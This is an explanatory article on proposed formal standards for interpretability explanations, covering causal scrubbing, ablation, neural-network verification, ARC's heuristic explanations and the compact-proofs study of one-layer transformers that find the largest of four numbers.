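# Compact proofs and heuristic explanations as formal standards for interpretability

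## What does it mean to hold an explanation of a neural network to a formal standard?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain trained neural networks by reverse engineering the computation that the numbers inside them carry out. Researchers have no agreed way to test whether such an explanation is good or how much it leaves out, but they have proposed two formal tests. One, from 2024, measures an explanation by how short a proof about the network's performance it makes possible. The other, from 2022, measures an explanation by how well it lets someone predict the network's behaviour from its weights, using mathematical reasoning that stays open to correction. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research institute, developed the 2022 test and supported the work on the 2024 one.

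### Networks and circuits

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The network's weights are numbers used in this arithmetic. Training adjusts them gradually until the outputs are good, and then they stay fixed. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they change from input to input. The arithmetic is organized in layers, each of which multiplies the previous layer's activations by a matrix of weights and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers could do nothing that a single matrix couldn't. The simplest network of this kind is the multilayer perceptron (MLP),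 which alternates matrices with nonlinear functions. Each number in its middle layers is the activation of one neuron.

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of activations for each token's position, called the residual stream. Every component reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it. MLP blocks process each position separately, while attention heads carry information between positions. At each token, a head scores that token and the ones before it, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and mixes information from those positions in those proportions. After the last layer, a matrix turns the activations at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The token with the highest logit is the model's prediction.

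A typical claim in mechanistic interpretability is that a circuit, a subset of the network's components and the connections between them, produces some behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the induction circuit as an example. If the text so far is A B C A B, a sensible guess for the next token is C, because C followed B last time. In a transformer with two layers of attention and no MLPs, a head in the first layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so C's position also carries information about the B before it. At the second B, a head in the second layer (the induction head) attends to C's position because it carries that information, and raises C's logit. Decent evidence supports this explanation. Removing induction heads damages the model's ability to pick up patterns from its context, and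 the heads appear abruptly during training, just when that ability improves.

### Rival stories and partial stories

An explanation like this can fit the facts while other explanations fit them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network is small enough that they could run every sub-network on its own, and they found 85 that compute XOR perfectly. The neurons in each of these circuits can be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. That makes more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another, and all of them meet the field's usual criteria. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median count from 38 to 910,000. Preferring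 the sparsest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one either.

These numbers may not carry over to large models, because Boolean functions are an unusual task and the count fell when a network had to learn several functions at once. Méloux and colleagues also concede that someone who only wants to predict or control a network can accept several explanations. But anyone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs needs a further way to choose among them.

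A second problem is that explanations are incomplete. According to a survey by Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain. They complain that current practice rewards persuasive explanations over ones that are faithful to the network. Researchers pick favourable examples, and different methods use incompatible metrics. Barez and colleagues propose a common set of measurements, such as completeness and stability across random seeds, but admit that the thresholds for success may have no theoretical grounding.

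### Ablation and causal scrubbing

The usual empirical check is ablation, which means disabling part of the network and measuring the effect on its performance. If the circuit is right, disabling it should ruin the behaviour, and disabling everything else should leave the behaviour intact. Zero ablation sets a component's activations to zero, mean ablation sets them to their average over a dataset, and resampling ablation replaces them with the component's activations on another, randomly chosen input.

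*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues for resampling activations rather than setting them to zero. Someone who says that a component doesn't matter for a task usually means that it carries no information relevant to the task, rather than that the network would still work with zeros there. Resampling fits this meaning because a resampled activation looks normal except that it has lost its connection to the current input.

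Causal scrubbing applies this idea to a whole explanation. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of computations and states which part of the network corresponds to each step. For example, the hypothesis about a network that receives three numbers might be that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second, component D combines the two checks, and component C is irrelevant. If so, replacing A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4) should not hurt performance, since 5 and 8 both pass the check. C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm works back from the output towards the input, replacing activations with ones from inputs chosen at random among those the hypothesis permits. The score is the share of the network's original performance that remains after these replacements.

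Redwood Research tested the simple explanation of the induction circuit on a two-layer attention-only model, using web text where induction is likely to help, and it recovered 35% of the performance. The team then revised the hypothesis to let the induction head match on three consecutive tokens instead of one, allow some extra routes for information from the first layer, and give special treatment to three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token. This version recovered 86%. In a second experiment, on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, the score fell from 88% to 72% as the hypothesis became more specific about how the model does it. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later commented under the Redwood Research post that causal scrubbing makes explanations look bad because "they actually are unimpressive", and that the results helped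 persuade the group to give up interpretability research.

Causal scrubbing can only swap activations between inputs in the dataset, so a good score is an average over those inputs and is weak evidence about rare or unfamiliar ones. If two features always occur together in the data, the method can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. Some false hypotheses also pass, as in an example from Redwood Research where a network uses a shortcut, along with a second mechanism that suppresses the shortcut where it doesn't apply. On inputs where the shortcut works, the second mechanism only hurts performance, so an explanation that ignores it can score better than it should.

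Simpler ablation scores have a related weakness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that automated search methods had found in pretrained language models. They counted a circuit as worse if it gave the full model's answer less often on fresh prompts. The standard score, which measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's, was higher for the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. They also generated circuits for a task about comparing years by swapping components in and out of a published circuit. With zero ablation, the worse of these circuits scored higher in 53.4% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Their test of which circuit is worse also relies on resampling, so the study compares one ablation measure with another rather than with the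 true mechanism. Still, if two reasonable versions of the test disagree this often, a high score on either is weak evidence.

### Formal verification

Computer scientists have long addressed the limits of testing with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated specification on every input the specification covers. For neural networks, the specification is usually local robustness, which requires the network to assign the same class to every input within a small radius ε of a reference input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual competition that consists largely of such problems. A problem might give the software a classifier of handwritten digits, an image and a value of ε, and the software must prove the property or produce a counterexample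 before time runs out. The winning program works through the network layer by layer, computing upper and lower bounds on each activation over a whole range of inputs. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. After seven rounds, Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

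A local guarantee covers only the inputs near one given input, and broader guarantees take more computation. Global robustness requires similar outputs for any two inputs that are close together, so a verifier has to reason about two runs of the network at once. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), which presents a faster global method, reports that local tools can handle networks with thousands of neurons, while earlier global tools could handle only tens.

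Interpretability researchers mostly care about another kind of global claim, about average performance, such as the claim that a network answers correctly on at least 95% of all inputs of a certain type. Local robustness at a handful of points doesn't imply this, and even a perfectly robust network can give wrong answers. Running the network on every input and counting the correct answers would prove such a claim, but in practice there are too many inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 different texts of only twenty tokens. A feasible proof has to handle huge numbers of inputs together, which requires using some knowledge of how the network works.

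### The two proposals

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) seeks theorems about the overall performance of one particular trained network. Earlier proofs, according to the paper, concern either training procedures in general or the local robustness of particular models. The theorems have the form E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b, where t is an input drawn from a chosen distribution, l is its correct label, M(t) is the network's output, f is a scoring rule such as accuracy, and b is the guaranteed lower bound on the average score. An explanation meets the standard if it leads to a proof that is much shorter than checking every input and still gives a b close to the true performance. This is hard to achieve because the proof must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, which the paper calls pessimal ablation. A valid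 proof covers the entire distribution rather than only a sample.

Heuristic explanations, also known as heuristic arguments, are older and less finished than compact proofs. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of ARC introduced the idea in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), where they asked for a formal account of how mathematicians routinely deduce a best guess about a quantity without being able to prove it. ARC wants an explanation to identify enough of the structure in a network's weights for a calculation to predict the network's behaviour accurately. The calculation treats two quantities as unrelated unless the explanation identifies a connection between them. Its result is defeasible, meaning that it may be revised if someone points out more structure. Redwood Research credits ARC's thinking as a strong influence on causal scrubbing.

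ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) illustrates the difference between proofs and heuristic explanations with a circuit from an image classifier, in which a neuron that detects curves feeds a later curve detector. To prove that the later neuron responds to curves, a researcher would have to rule out that some other neuron, a sort of anti-curve detector, cancels the signal on the way. Most interpretability researchers would assume that no such neuron exists unless somebody found one, and a heuristic explanation can rest on the same assumption. For this reason, ARC regards proof as too strict a standard for large networks, though it welcomed the compact-proofs work as a stepping stone. However, a heuristic estimate comes with no guarantee, and overlooked structure can make it badly wrong.

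ARC's version also drops the common expectation that a human can understand an explanation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* accepts that the explanation of a network might be as large as the network and just as unreadable to a human, as long as an algorithm can use it. The goal is "full, algorithmic understanding", whereas most of the field aims for partial, human understanding.

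## How can the length of a proof measure understanding?

A compact proof establishes that E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b, meaning that a trained network's true average score, which Gross and colleagues write as s̄, is at least b. In their experiments, the scoring rule f is accuracy (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), and all inputs are equally likely. The theorem can also use other scoring rules and input distributions, so someone worried about unusual inputs can choose a very broad distribution or give those inputs more weight. This takes little extra work because the proofs divide the inputs into groups and bound the score on each group separately.

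### The computation and the argument

The proof uses a program, C, that takes a network's weights and returns a number. An argument, Q, shows that for any network M′ of the same architecture, C(M′) is at most the true average score of M′. Running C on the weights of the actual network, M, gives the bound b = C(M). The full proof consists of Q and a trace of this run, which records every arithmetic step.

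Because Q holds for all weights, a mistaken explanation can't produce a false theorem. A researcher who designs C around a mechanism that the network doesn't use still gets a valid bound, but probably a low one.

Nearly all of the proof's length is in the trace. The network's weights take up much more space than any reasonable Q, so Gross and colleagues ignore Q and measure the proof's length by the computation needed to run C. They report this computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic, and as asymptotic complexity, which is how fast it grows with the size of the network and its input. The length of the program doesn't matter. A program that checks every possible input fits in a few lines of code, as Gross, Agrawal and colleagues showed in the talk *Compact Proofs* (2024), but its trace is enormous.

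Proof length also excludes the work of finding the proof. A researcher can study the network for months, or let a computer search for a useful way to simplify it, and only the computation that checks the result counts. For example, when C needs to break a matrix into simpler factors, Gross and colleagues count only the arithmetic that confirms the factors are valid. They leave rounding errors for later work. Q concerns exact real numbers, but computers round, so a complete proof would need a bound on these errors. They expect existing methods to provide one.

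### Length against tightness

The proofs at the two extremes require no understanding of the network. The brute-force proof, which consists of running the network on every input, gives an exact bound but is usually far too long. The empty proof uses only the fact that accuracy can't be below zero. It requires no computation and gives b = 0, a bound that holds for any network.

A prover can also run the network on some of the inputs and count all the others as wrong. Jason Gross, who led the work, pointed out to the podcast host Daniel Filan (*Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, 2025) that the bound then rises in a straight line with the length of the proof. If the network is always right, checking half of the inputs proves 50% accuracy. If it sometimes errs, the prover can select inputs that the network gets right, and the bound rises until it reaches the true accuracy.

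This line is the baseline that an explanation has to beat. Gross and colleagues measure tightness as b/s̄, the share of the true accuracy that the proof guarantees, and plot it against length. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write that a good explanation should push out the Pareto frontier, the curve formed by the tightest bound available at each length.

An explanation can shorten the trace because a network that generalizes doesn't treat every input as a special case. If the explanation identifies inputs that the network handles in the same way, C can deal with them together. C works with a simplified version of the network and must allow for the largest error that the simplification could cause, so the bound is tighter when the explanation is more faithful.

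Brute force takes roughly as many steps as the number of weights times the number of inputs. Gross also suggested that a very good explanation would bring this closer to the number of weights plus the number of inputs, which is about what it takes to look at each weight and each input once.

### A small example

Suppose a model takes two whole numbers, x and y, each from 1 to 64, and is right whenever its output is positive. Someone who knows nothing about how the model works has to check all 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs.

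Now suppose that the output is a sum, u(x) + w(y). C can evaluate u and w at 64 inputs each, for a total of 128 evaluations. It then adds the smallest value of u to each w(y). Wherever the result is positive, C counts all 64 pairs with that y as right. Here Q takes one sentence: if w(y) plus the smallest value of u is positive, then w(y) plus any other value of u is positive too.

If u ranges from 5 to 9 and w is always at least −4, every sum is at least 1, so the short proof covers every pair. Without the explanation, 128 evaluations would cover only 64 pairs, or 1.6% of the total.

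But suppose that a single y has w(y) = −6. The smallest sum for this y is 5 − 6 = −1, so C cannot certify any of the 64 pairs that contain it, and the proof certifies 4,032 of 4,096 pairs, or 98.4%. The model may still be right on many of those 64 pairs, since it succeeds whenever u(x) is above 6. Computing the 64 sums one by one would certify the pairs it gets right, but would make the proof somewhat longer.

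### Pessimal ablation

In this example, C performs a pessimal ablation by replacing every u(x) with the lowest value u takes. If the model still answers correctly, the details C replaced weren't necessary for the right answer.

Ordinary ablation uses more typical values, which can make a model look better than it is. If u averages 7, mean ablation replaces every u(x) with 7. The troublesome y then gives 7 − 6 = 1, and the model appears to be right on every pair, even though it fails wherever u(x) is 5. Resampling ablation replaces u(x) with the value of u at a randomly chosen x. In this model, that gives the true accuracy on average, but a limited number of draws gives only an estimate, while pessimal ablation guarantees a lower bound on the accuracy.

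Trying every harmful combination of values could take as much computation as brute force. Gross and colleagues therefore construct a smaller set of artificial inputs, and Q shows that good performance on these implies good performance on the real inputs. The small example has 64 artificial inputs, each combining one y with the worst value of u. Artificial inputs may combine values that never occur together in real ones. In a transformer, two components often depend on the same token, and the token that is worst for one may be harmless for the other. If C bounds the components separately to save time, it has to add both worst cases even if no token produces both.

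A proof must also cover things that most explanations never mention. Gross compared this to explaining how a person grows by describing the processes of growth, then listing every poison that could kill the person and showing that nothing in the body acts like any of them. Gross told Filan that interpretability researchers spend little time on the equivalent task for networks.

### Unexplained dimensionality

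To test whether shorter proofs reflect more understanding, Gross and colleagues needed a separate measure of understanding. They used unexplained dimensionality, which is the number of free parameters needed to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming that the structure used in the proof is correct. They divide the model into parts whose structure the proof uses and black boxes, whose values the proof only computes. The unexplained dimensionality is the sum of the dimensions of all the black boxes. For example, a black box that assigns two real numbers to each of 64 tokens contributes 2 × 64 = 128 dimensions.

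In the small example, brute force treats the whole model as a black box with 4,096 dimensions, while splitting the output into u and w leaves 128. If w were a straight line, two numbers would describe it, and the total would fall to 66. Falsely claiming that w is a straight line would reduce the total just as much, but it would weaken the bound, because C would have to allow for the largest departure from the line.

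Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs about their small transformers tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two measures would probably rise together to some extent even if neither had much to do with understanding. The many independent values in a black box add unexplained dimensions, and they also lengthen the proof because C must go through them.

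### Understanding or compressibility?

A short proof might show only that the network's behaviour is compressible. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) illustrate the difference between compression and understanding with the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who condensed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary records into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by copying them in shorthand, without learning anything about planets. Queloz and Beckmann argue that understanding something means having a mental model of how its parts depend on one another. Such a model lets people predict what they would otherwise have to store, so understanding leads to compression but isn't the same thing.

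Compressing the file of a network's weights doesn't shorten a proof about the network, because whoever checks the proof must unpack the file and run the network as before. Gross emphasized to Filan that the goal is to shorten the record of the computation on all inputs, not the description of the network. If a network always finds the largest of several numbers, "it computes max" fully describes its behaviour but doesn't explain how it does so. A proof has to connect that description to the actual weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) similarly notes that, in a method for splitting a network's weights into simple components, a short description of the components that matter for an input is only a proxy for a short description of the computation they perform.

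Proof length is also harder to game than the score from causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's resampling test. Gross noted that the whole network counts as an excellent explanation of itself under causal scrubbing, but turning that explanation into a proof gives a long, brute-force proof.

The case for the standard comes largely from experience with small networks. Gross told Filan that every time he and his colleagues had trouble shortening a proof, they found on inspection that there was something about the network they didn't understand. ARC also concluded that the shorter proofs better explain why the network is accurate, and compared this to the common view among mathematicians that shorter proofs offer more insight.

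But some ways to shorten a proof have little to do with the particular network. Gross and colleagues save computation by storing intermediate results and by using mathematical properties of attention that hold for any weights. In the small example, anyone who sees that the model adds two terms can write the 128-evaluation proof without knowing why u and w take the values they do.

A more serious problem is that most of the trace isn't about the mechanism. Gross distinguishes between explaining how a network could do the task and explaining why these particular weights come close to doing it that way. In the small networks studied so far, analysing an idealized model of the mechanism takes very little computation, and almost the entire trace goes into bounding the difference between that model and the real weights. Proof length therefore mainly measures how much computation someone needs to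 show that the difference is harmless, which can be a lot even for a researcher who has the mechanism exactly right.

Gross and colleagues partly concede this. They interpret loose bounds as a sign of gaps in understanding, and say that the challenges in proofs are challenges in understanding networks. But they also suspect that often no short explanation exists for why the small leftover terms in a network don't add up to something large. If so, the lack of a short, tight proof is only weak evidence against understanding, though having one is still decent evidence for it.

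Gross and colleagues also admit that their proofs brought no qualitatively new insights about the network. At a conference, they asked why using more structure doesn't always improve the bound. They answer in the paper that more understanding allows more compression, which loses detail unless the network is perfectly compressible. The bound alone is therefore a poor way to compare explanations whose proofs differ in length.

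Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more favourable. They assessed four approaches against criteria from the philosophy of science and found compact proofs promising because the method directly rewards both accuracy and simplicity. Their assessment isn't entirely independent, since Jaburi also works on compact proofs. They also acknowledge that interpretability has no settled measure of simplicity. One could use the number of entities an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures may rank explanations differently. Proof length adds another candidate, the amount of computation required.

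Even a proof that captures the mechanism might not help a human reader. Gross hopes that proofs can serve as a target for AI systems that search for explanations, since a valid proof is hard to fake. Filan worried about reading the resulting proof and feeling unenlightened. Gross replied that a sufficiently compact proof would at least show that the explanation exists, and was optimistic about then translating it into terms a person can follow. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) more cautiously describes the link between compressibility and interpretability as a conjecture that researchers usually leave implicit, and its formal results don't assume the conjecture.

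Queloz and Beckmann give a reason to doubt that the translation will be easy. They argue that people condense what they understand into a few principles partly because they have to demonstrate it and teach it to others. A system trained only to predict doesn't have to do either, and may end up with what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complex to read. An automated search for the proof with the fewest FLOPs might well find one that is also too complex to read.

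## What did the proofs about a one-layer transformer show?

Gross and colleagues first tried compact proofs on transformers that find the largest of K whole numbers, a task they call Max-of-K. They chose such a simple task because formal verification is demanding even for ordinary software, and they wanted to know whether it was possible at all to reason about a network's overall behaviour with less computation than brute force. In the main experiments K is 4, the longest sequence length for which they could run the brute-force proof, so they could compare every bound with the true accuracy.

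### How the models find the largest number

The numbers run from 0 to 63, so the vocabulary has 64 tokens and there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. Each model has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP, and a residual stream of 32 numbers per position. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the total. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of all sequences. The team also ran the proofs on another 604 models, with K equal to 5, 10 or 20 and, in one batch, a vocabulary of 128.

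A model this small is easy to write out. It makes its prediction at the last position, so the last token, q, has a special role. Leaving aside some small terms that depend on position, the logit for answer j on the sequence t1, t2, t3, q is

logit(j) = a1·V(t1, j) + a2·V(t2, j) + a3·V(t3, j) + a4·V(q, j) + D(q, j)

Here a1 to a4 are the proportions of the head's attention that go to each of the four tokens. The proportion for a token t is exp(A(q, t)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all four tokens. A, V and D are 64-by-64 tables, which are products of the model's weight matrices. A contains the attention scores, V contains what the head adds to each logit when it attends to a token, and D contains what the last token adds to each logit without going through the head.

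The team studied one model by hand and then confirmed that the same description fits the rest. In table A, the score hardly depends on the last token and rises steadily with the number attended to. A singular-value decomposition makes this precise by writing the table as a sum of rank-one pieces, each a column multiplied by a row, with a singular value that gives the piece's size. The first singular value is about 7,800 and the second about 13 (measured before a constant rescaling of the scores), so the first piece is almost the whole table. Its column is nearly constant, and its row increases with the number attended to.

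The score rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by 1. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention (exp(1.24)) as the number just below it. On the sequence 12, 40, 39, 5, about 77% of the attention goes to 40 and nearly all the rest to 39.

Table V then copies the attended number by raising its logit by about 22 more than the other logits, on average. Copying fails for the numbers from 0 to about 6, but this hardly matters because only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of such small numbers. Table D and the terms for position have little effect. When the team set the positional part of the attention scores to zero, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%.

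### Brute force and the cubic proof

The brute-force proof takes about 2^47 FLOPs and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92%.

The next proof in order of length is the cubic proof, which requires computation that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average, which is at its worst when all the weight falls on the worst value. Applied directly, this gives a bound of 0%, because in the worst case the head puts no attention on the largest number. Gross and colleagues therefore needed a version that tracks how much attention each token can draw.

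Suppose a sequence contains two different numbers, x and y, besides its largest and its last. One could replace y with a second x, or x with a second y. The team proved that, for any wrong answer j, if one replacement raises j's logit relative to the right answer's, the other lowers it. The model therefore does at least as well on the original sequence as on the worse of the two altered ones. So C, the program that computes the bound, only has to examine "pure" sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the model is right on 12, 12, 50, 20 and on 30, 30, 50, 20, in any order of the first three numbers, it must also be right on 12, 30, 50, 20.

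C then counts the sequences that this argument covers. For example, the largest number might be 50 and the last 20, with 45 of the 50 smaller numbers passing the test when they fill both remaining places. C certifies every sequence that fills those places with any of the 45. Since 50 can be in any of the first three positions, that makes 3 × 45² = 6,075 sequences out of 3 × 50² = 7,500. C doesn't count a sequence with even one number that failed, although the model may well be right on it. C also assumes the worst about the order of the numbers, which weakens the result only slightly because position has little effect on these models' output.

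The cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average and takes about 2^25 FLOPs, about four million times fewer than brute force. Based on the reported FLOP count for brute force, that is enough computation to check about four sequences.

The compute saved grows quickly with K. For K = 20, brute force would take about 2^148 FLOPs, which the team estimates is 2^70 times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4%. For K = 5 and K = 10, with the original vocabulary, it guaranteed 94.1% and 91.4%. The team could only estimate the true accuracies by sampling, and the estimates were all 99.5% or higher.

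This is a success for proofs, but it depends little on the explanation of how the models work. The argument about pure sequences holds for any transformer with one attention layer and no MLP, whatever its weights. The proof uses the fact that position hardly matters, and its bound would be poor if position mattered more. It doesn't use the discovery that attention rises with the size of the number. Gross and colleagues say that the cubic proof involves only a small amount of mechanistic understanding.

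### The sub-cubic proof

Gross told Filan that he looks for shorter proofs by fixing the length first, deciding for example that it may grow only with the square of the vocabulary size. He then goes through each part of the network and asks how much of its variation he can capture within that limit. A quadratic limit rules out going through every combination of largest number, last number and third number, so C has to take advantage of what the model learned.

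C needs less computation because the head attends less to a number the further it is below the largest. In the model the team studied by hand, when the head attends to the largest number, the right logit usually leads every other logit by at least 7. A smaller number with the head's full attention could typically push a wrong logit up by about 43. If that number is only one below the largest, it gets about a third as much attention, so it could still add about 13 to the wrong logit, enough to change the answer. At three below, it could add only about 1.1, and at four below, 0.3. Once the gap is wide enough, C can assume the most harmful smaller numbers without checking which ones a sequence contains.

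The proof includes a list of the minimum gap required in each case, usually between 1 and 5. C counts the sequences with narrower gaps, about 6.9% of the total, as wrong. Computing the list in the straightforward way takes longer than the brute-force proof, but only the computation needed to check the list counts towards the proof's length.

The other saving comes from bounding parts of the model separately. For instance, C computes the most harmful contribution that any last token could make through table D, then adds it to the contribution from each possible largest number. This avoids checking every combination of last token and largest number.

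The resulting sub-cubic proof takes about 2^21 FLOPs, a sixteenth as many as the cubic proof, and guarantees at least 70.2% accuracy. Without the "mean+diff trick", it would guarantee only 34.9%.

### The mean+diff trick

Adding separate worst cases gives a looser bound than necessary when they can't occur together. Suppose C must compute a lower bound on f(x, y) + g(y, z) over all values of x, y and z, but can go through only two variables at once in the time allowed. Adding the smallest value of f to the smallest value of g gives a valid bound, but the two minima may occur at different values of y.

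For example, let y be 0 or 1, and let

- f(x, 0) = 0 and f(x, 1) = 10 for every x;
- g(0, z) be either 9 or 11, depending on z, and g(1, z) be either −1 or 1.

The smallest possible sum is 0 + 9 = 9 when y is 0 and 10 − 1 = 9 when y is 1, so the true minimum is 9. The obvious method adds f = 0 from the case y = 0 to g = −1 from the case y = 1 and gets −1. If a positive sum means that the model is right, C fails to certify a model that is right every time.

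The trick moves the part of g that depends only on y over to f. For any function h,

f(x, y) + g(y, z) = [f(x, y) + h(y)] + [g(y, z) − h(y)]

so adding the smallest values of the two brackets still gives a valid lower bound. The best choice of h makes the second bracket nearly constant, and the mean of g(y, z) over z is a natural candidate. In the example, h(0) = 10 and h(1) = 0. The first bracket is then 10 whether y is 0 or 1, and the second is always either −1 or 1. The bound is 10 − 1 = 9, which is exactly right.

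In general, the bound falls short of the true minimum by at most the difference between the largest and smallest values of the second bracket. Here that difference is 2, however much f and g vary with y. But the trick helps only if g depends weakly on z. Otherwise, the new bound can be worse than the obvious one.

Gross and colleagues apply the trick by averaging over the last token, because they know from their interpretation that this token has little influence on how much attention the largest number gets. This doubles the bound with almost no extra computation, and is probably the study's clearest example of an explanation improving a proof. The step requires only modest insight, though, because someone has to know which variable hardly matters but not why.

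### Low-rank approximations

In the sub-cubic proof, C still computes tables A, V and D in full by multiplying weight matrices. The remaining strategies try to avoid this by using the fact that A is nearly rank one. C computes the rank-one part exactly and allows for the worst effect the remainder could have on the result. Only differences between scores in the same row affect attention, so C needs to bound how far apart two entries in a row of the remainder can be.

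If the leftover is the product of two matrices, P and R, then entry i minus entry j in row r is the sum over k of P(r, k) × [R(k, i) − R(k, j)]. This difference is at most the sum over k of |P(r, k)| times the spread of row k of R (its largest entry minus its smallest). C can calculate this bound without multiplying P by R. The team calls this the max row-diff trick.

There are ten ways of handling the leftover in A, five ways of handling D, and a choice of whether to use the mean+diff trick. That makes 100 sub-cubic strategies, and brute force and the cubic proof bring the total to 102. The main ones gave these results for K = 4, averaged over the 151 models, with FLOPs and unexplained dimensions rounded to powers of two:

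| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | FLOPs | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2^47 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2^25 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 34.9% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Low-rank A | 67.5% | 2^22 | 2^12 |
| Low-rank D | 63.3% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Low-rank A and D | 61.0% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Low-rank A, fewest multiplications | 31.6% | 2^21 | 2^12 |
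| Low-rank A and D, fewest multiplications | 28.3% | 2^21 | 2^13 |

The guarantees depend heavily on the max row-diff trick. When the team bounded the leftover in A by its largest singular value instead, the guarantee fell from 67.5% to 28.4%. The equivalent change for D left a guarantee that covers only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. In the last two rows of the table, C does almost no multiplication of the matrices behind A, and the worst-case allowances for structureless noise in those matrices compound.

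None of the five low-rank proofs in the table is measurably shorter than the plain sub-cubic proof, and one is longer. Their advantage is asymptotic, in that the computation needed to check A or D grows more slowly as the model gets bigger. This reduces the computation for the whole proof only slightly, because C still requires computing table V in full, which soon becomes the largest part. With a vocabulary of 128 and K = 10, the low-rank proofs were again no shorter. So in the models the team tested, the most detailed use of the interpretation weakened the guarantee without measurably reducing computation.

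Gross and colleagues could not find a way to compress table V. Perfect copying would require a table with equal positive entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and such a table has rank 64. Everything the head copies passes through a residual stream only 32 numbers wide, so V has a rank of at most 32, but the models still copy 64 tokens well enough. Gross and colleagues can see this from the finished table, but they found no way to show it without multiplying the matrices out, which they connect to a gap in their understanding of how low-rank copying works.

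### How strong is the evidence?

The paper's main conclusion is that shorter proofs "seem to require and provide more mechanistic understanding". "Seem" is the right word.

As evidence that shorter proofs require understanding, the team shows that they leave fewer unexplained dimensions. Nearly all of that relationship comes from the step from brute force to the cubic proof. Brute force treats the model as a list of 64 logits for each of 16.8 million sequences, which is 2^30 numbers. The cubic proof needs only the three tables and two small ones for position, about 12,800 numbers. This step also accounts for most of the reduction in FLOPs, and it mainly reflects the architecture, which the team knew before training anything. Among the sub-cubic proofs in the table, FLOPs and unexplained dimensions each vary by no more than a factor of about two. Unexplained dimensionality also doesn't reflect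 the mean+diff trick, the insight that doubled the bound.

Every sub-cubic proof that uses the rank-one approximation treats A as close to rank one, which is more accurate for some models than for others. To test the claim that faithful interpretations give tighter bounds, Gross and colleagues plotted tightness across models against the ratio of the first singular value to the second. Tightness rose with the ratio, most clearly for the proofs that bound the leftover by its largest singular value. For those proofs, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness (R² = 0.41). In the four sets of models with other values of K or a larger vocabulary, it accounted for between 22% and 42%.

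The effect is consistent but small. The tightness is about five percentage points higher for a model whose ratio is one standard deviation above the average than for one whose ratio is one standard deviation below it. Some such relationship is nearly inevitable, because the largest singular value of the leftover should be close to the second singular value of A. A model with a small second singular value therefore gets a smaller allowance for error largely by arithmetic. The comparison also varies the model while holding the explanation fixed. Using proofs to choose between rival explanations requires the opposite experiment, with one model and several explanations of differing quality.

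Comparing the 102 strategies comes closer to that experiment, but the pattern reverses, with strategies that use more understanding having worse bounds overall. Within each type of proof, a more faithful interpretation improves the bound. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

Some evidence supports the claim that short proofs provide understanding. The team found that replacing every row of D with the average row barely changed the bound, which shows that the direct path hardly depends on the last token. They also suggest trying many strategies on a model to see which gives the tightest bound. For example, if subtracting an average helps with one of the matrices, its rows must have much in common. A researcher could also learn these facts about the model by looking at the tables.

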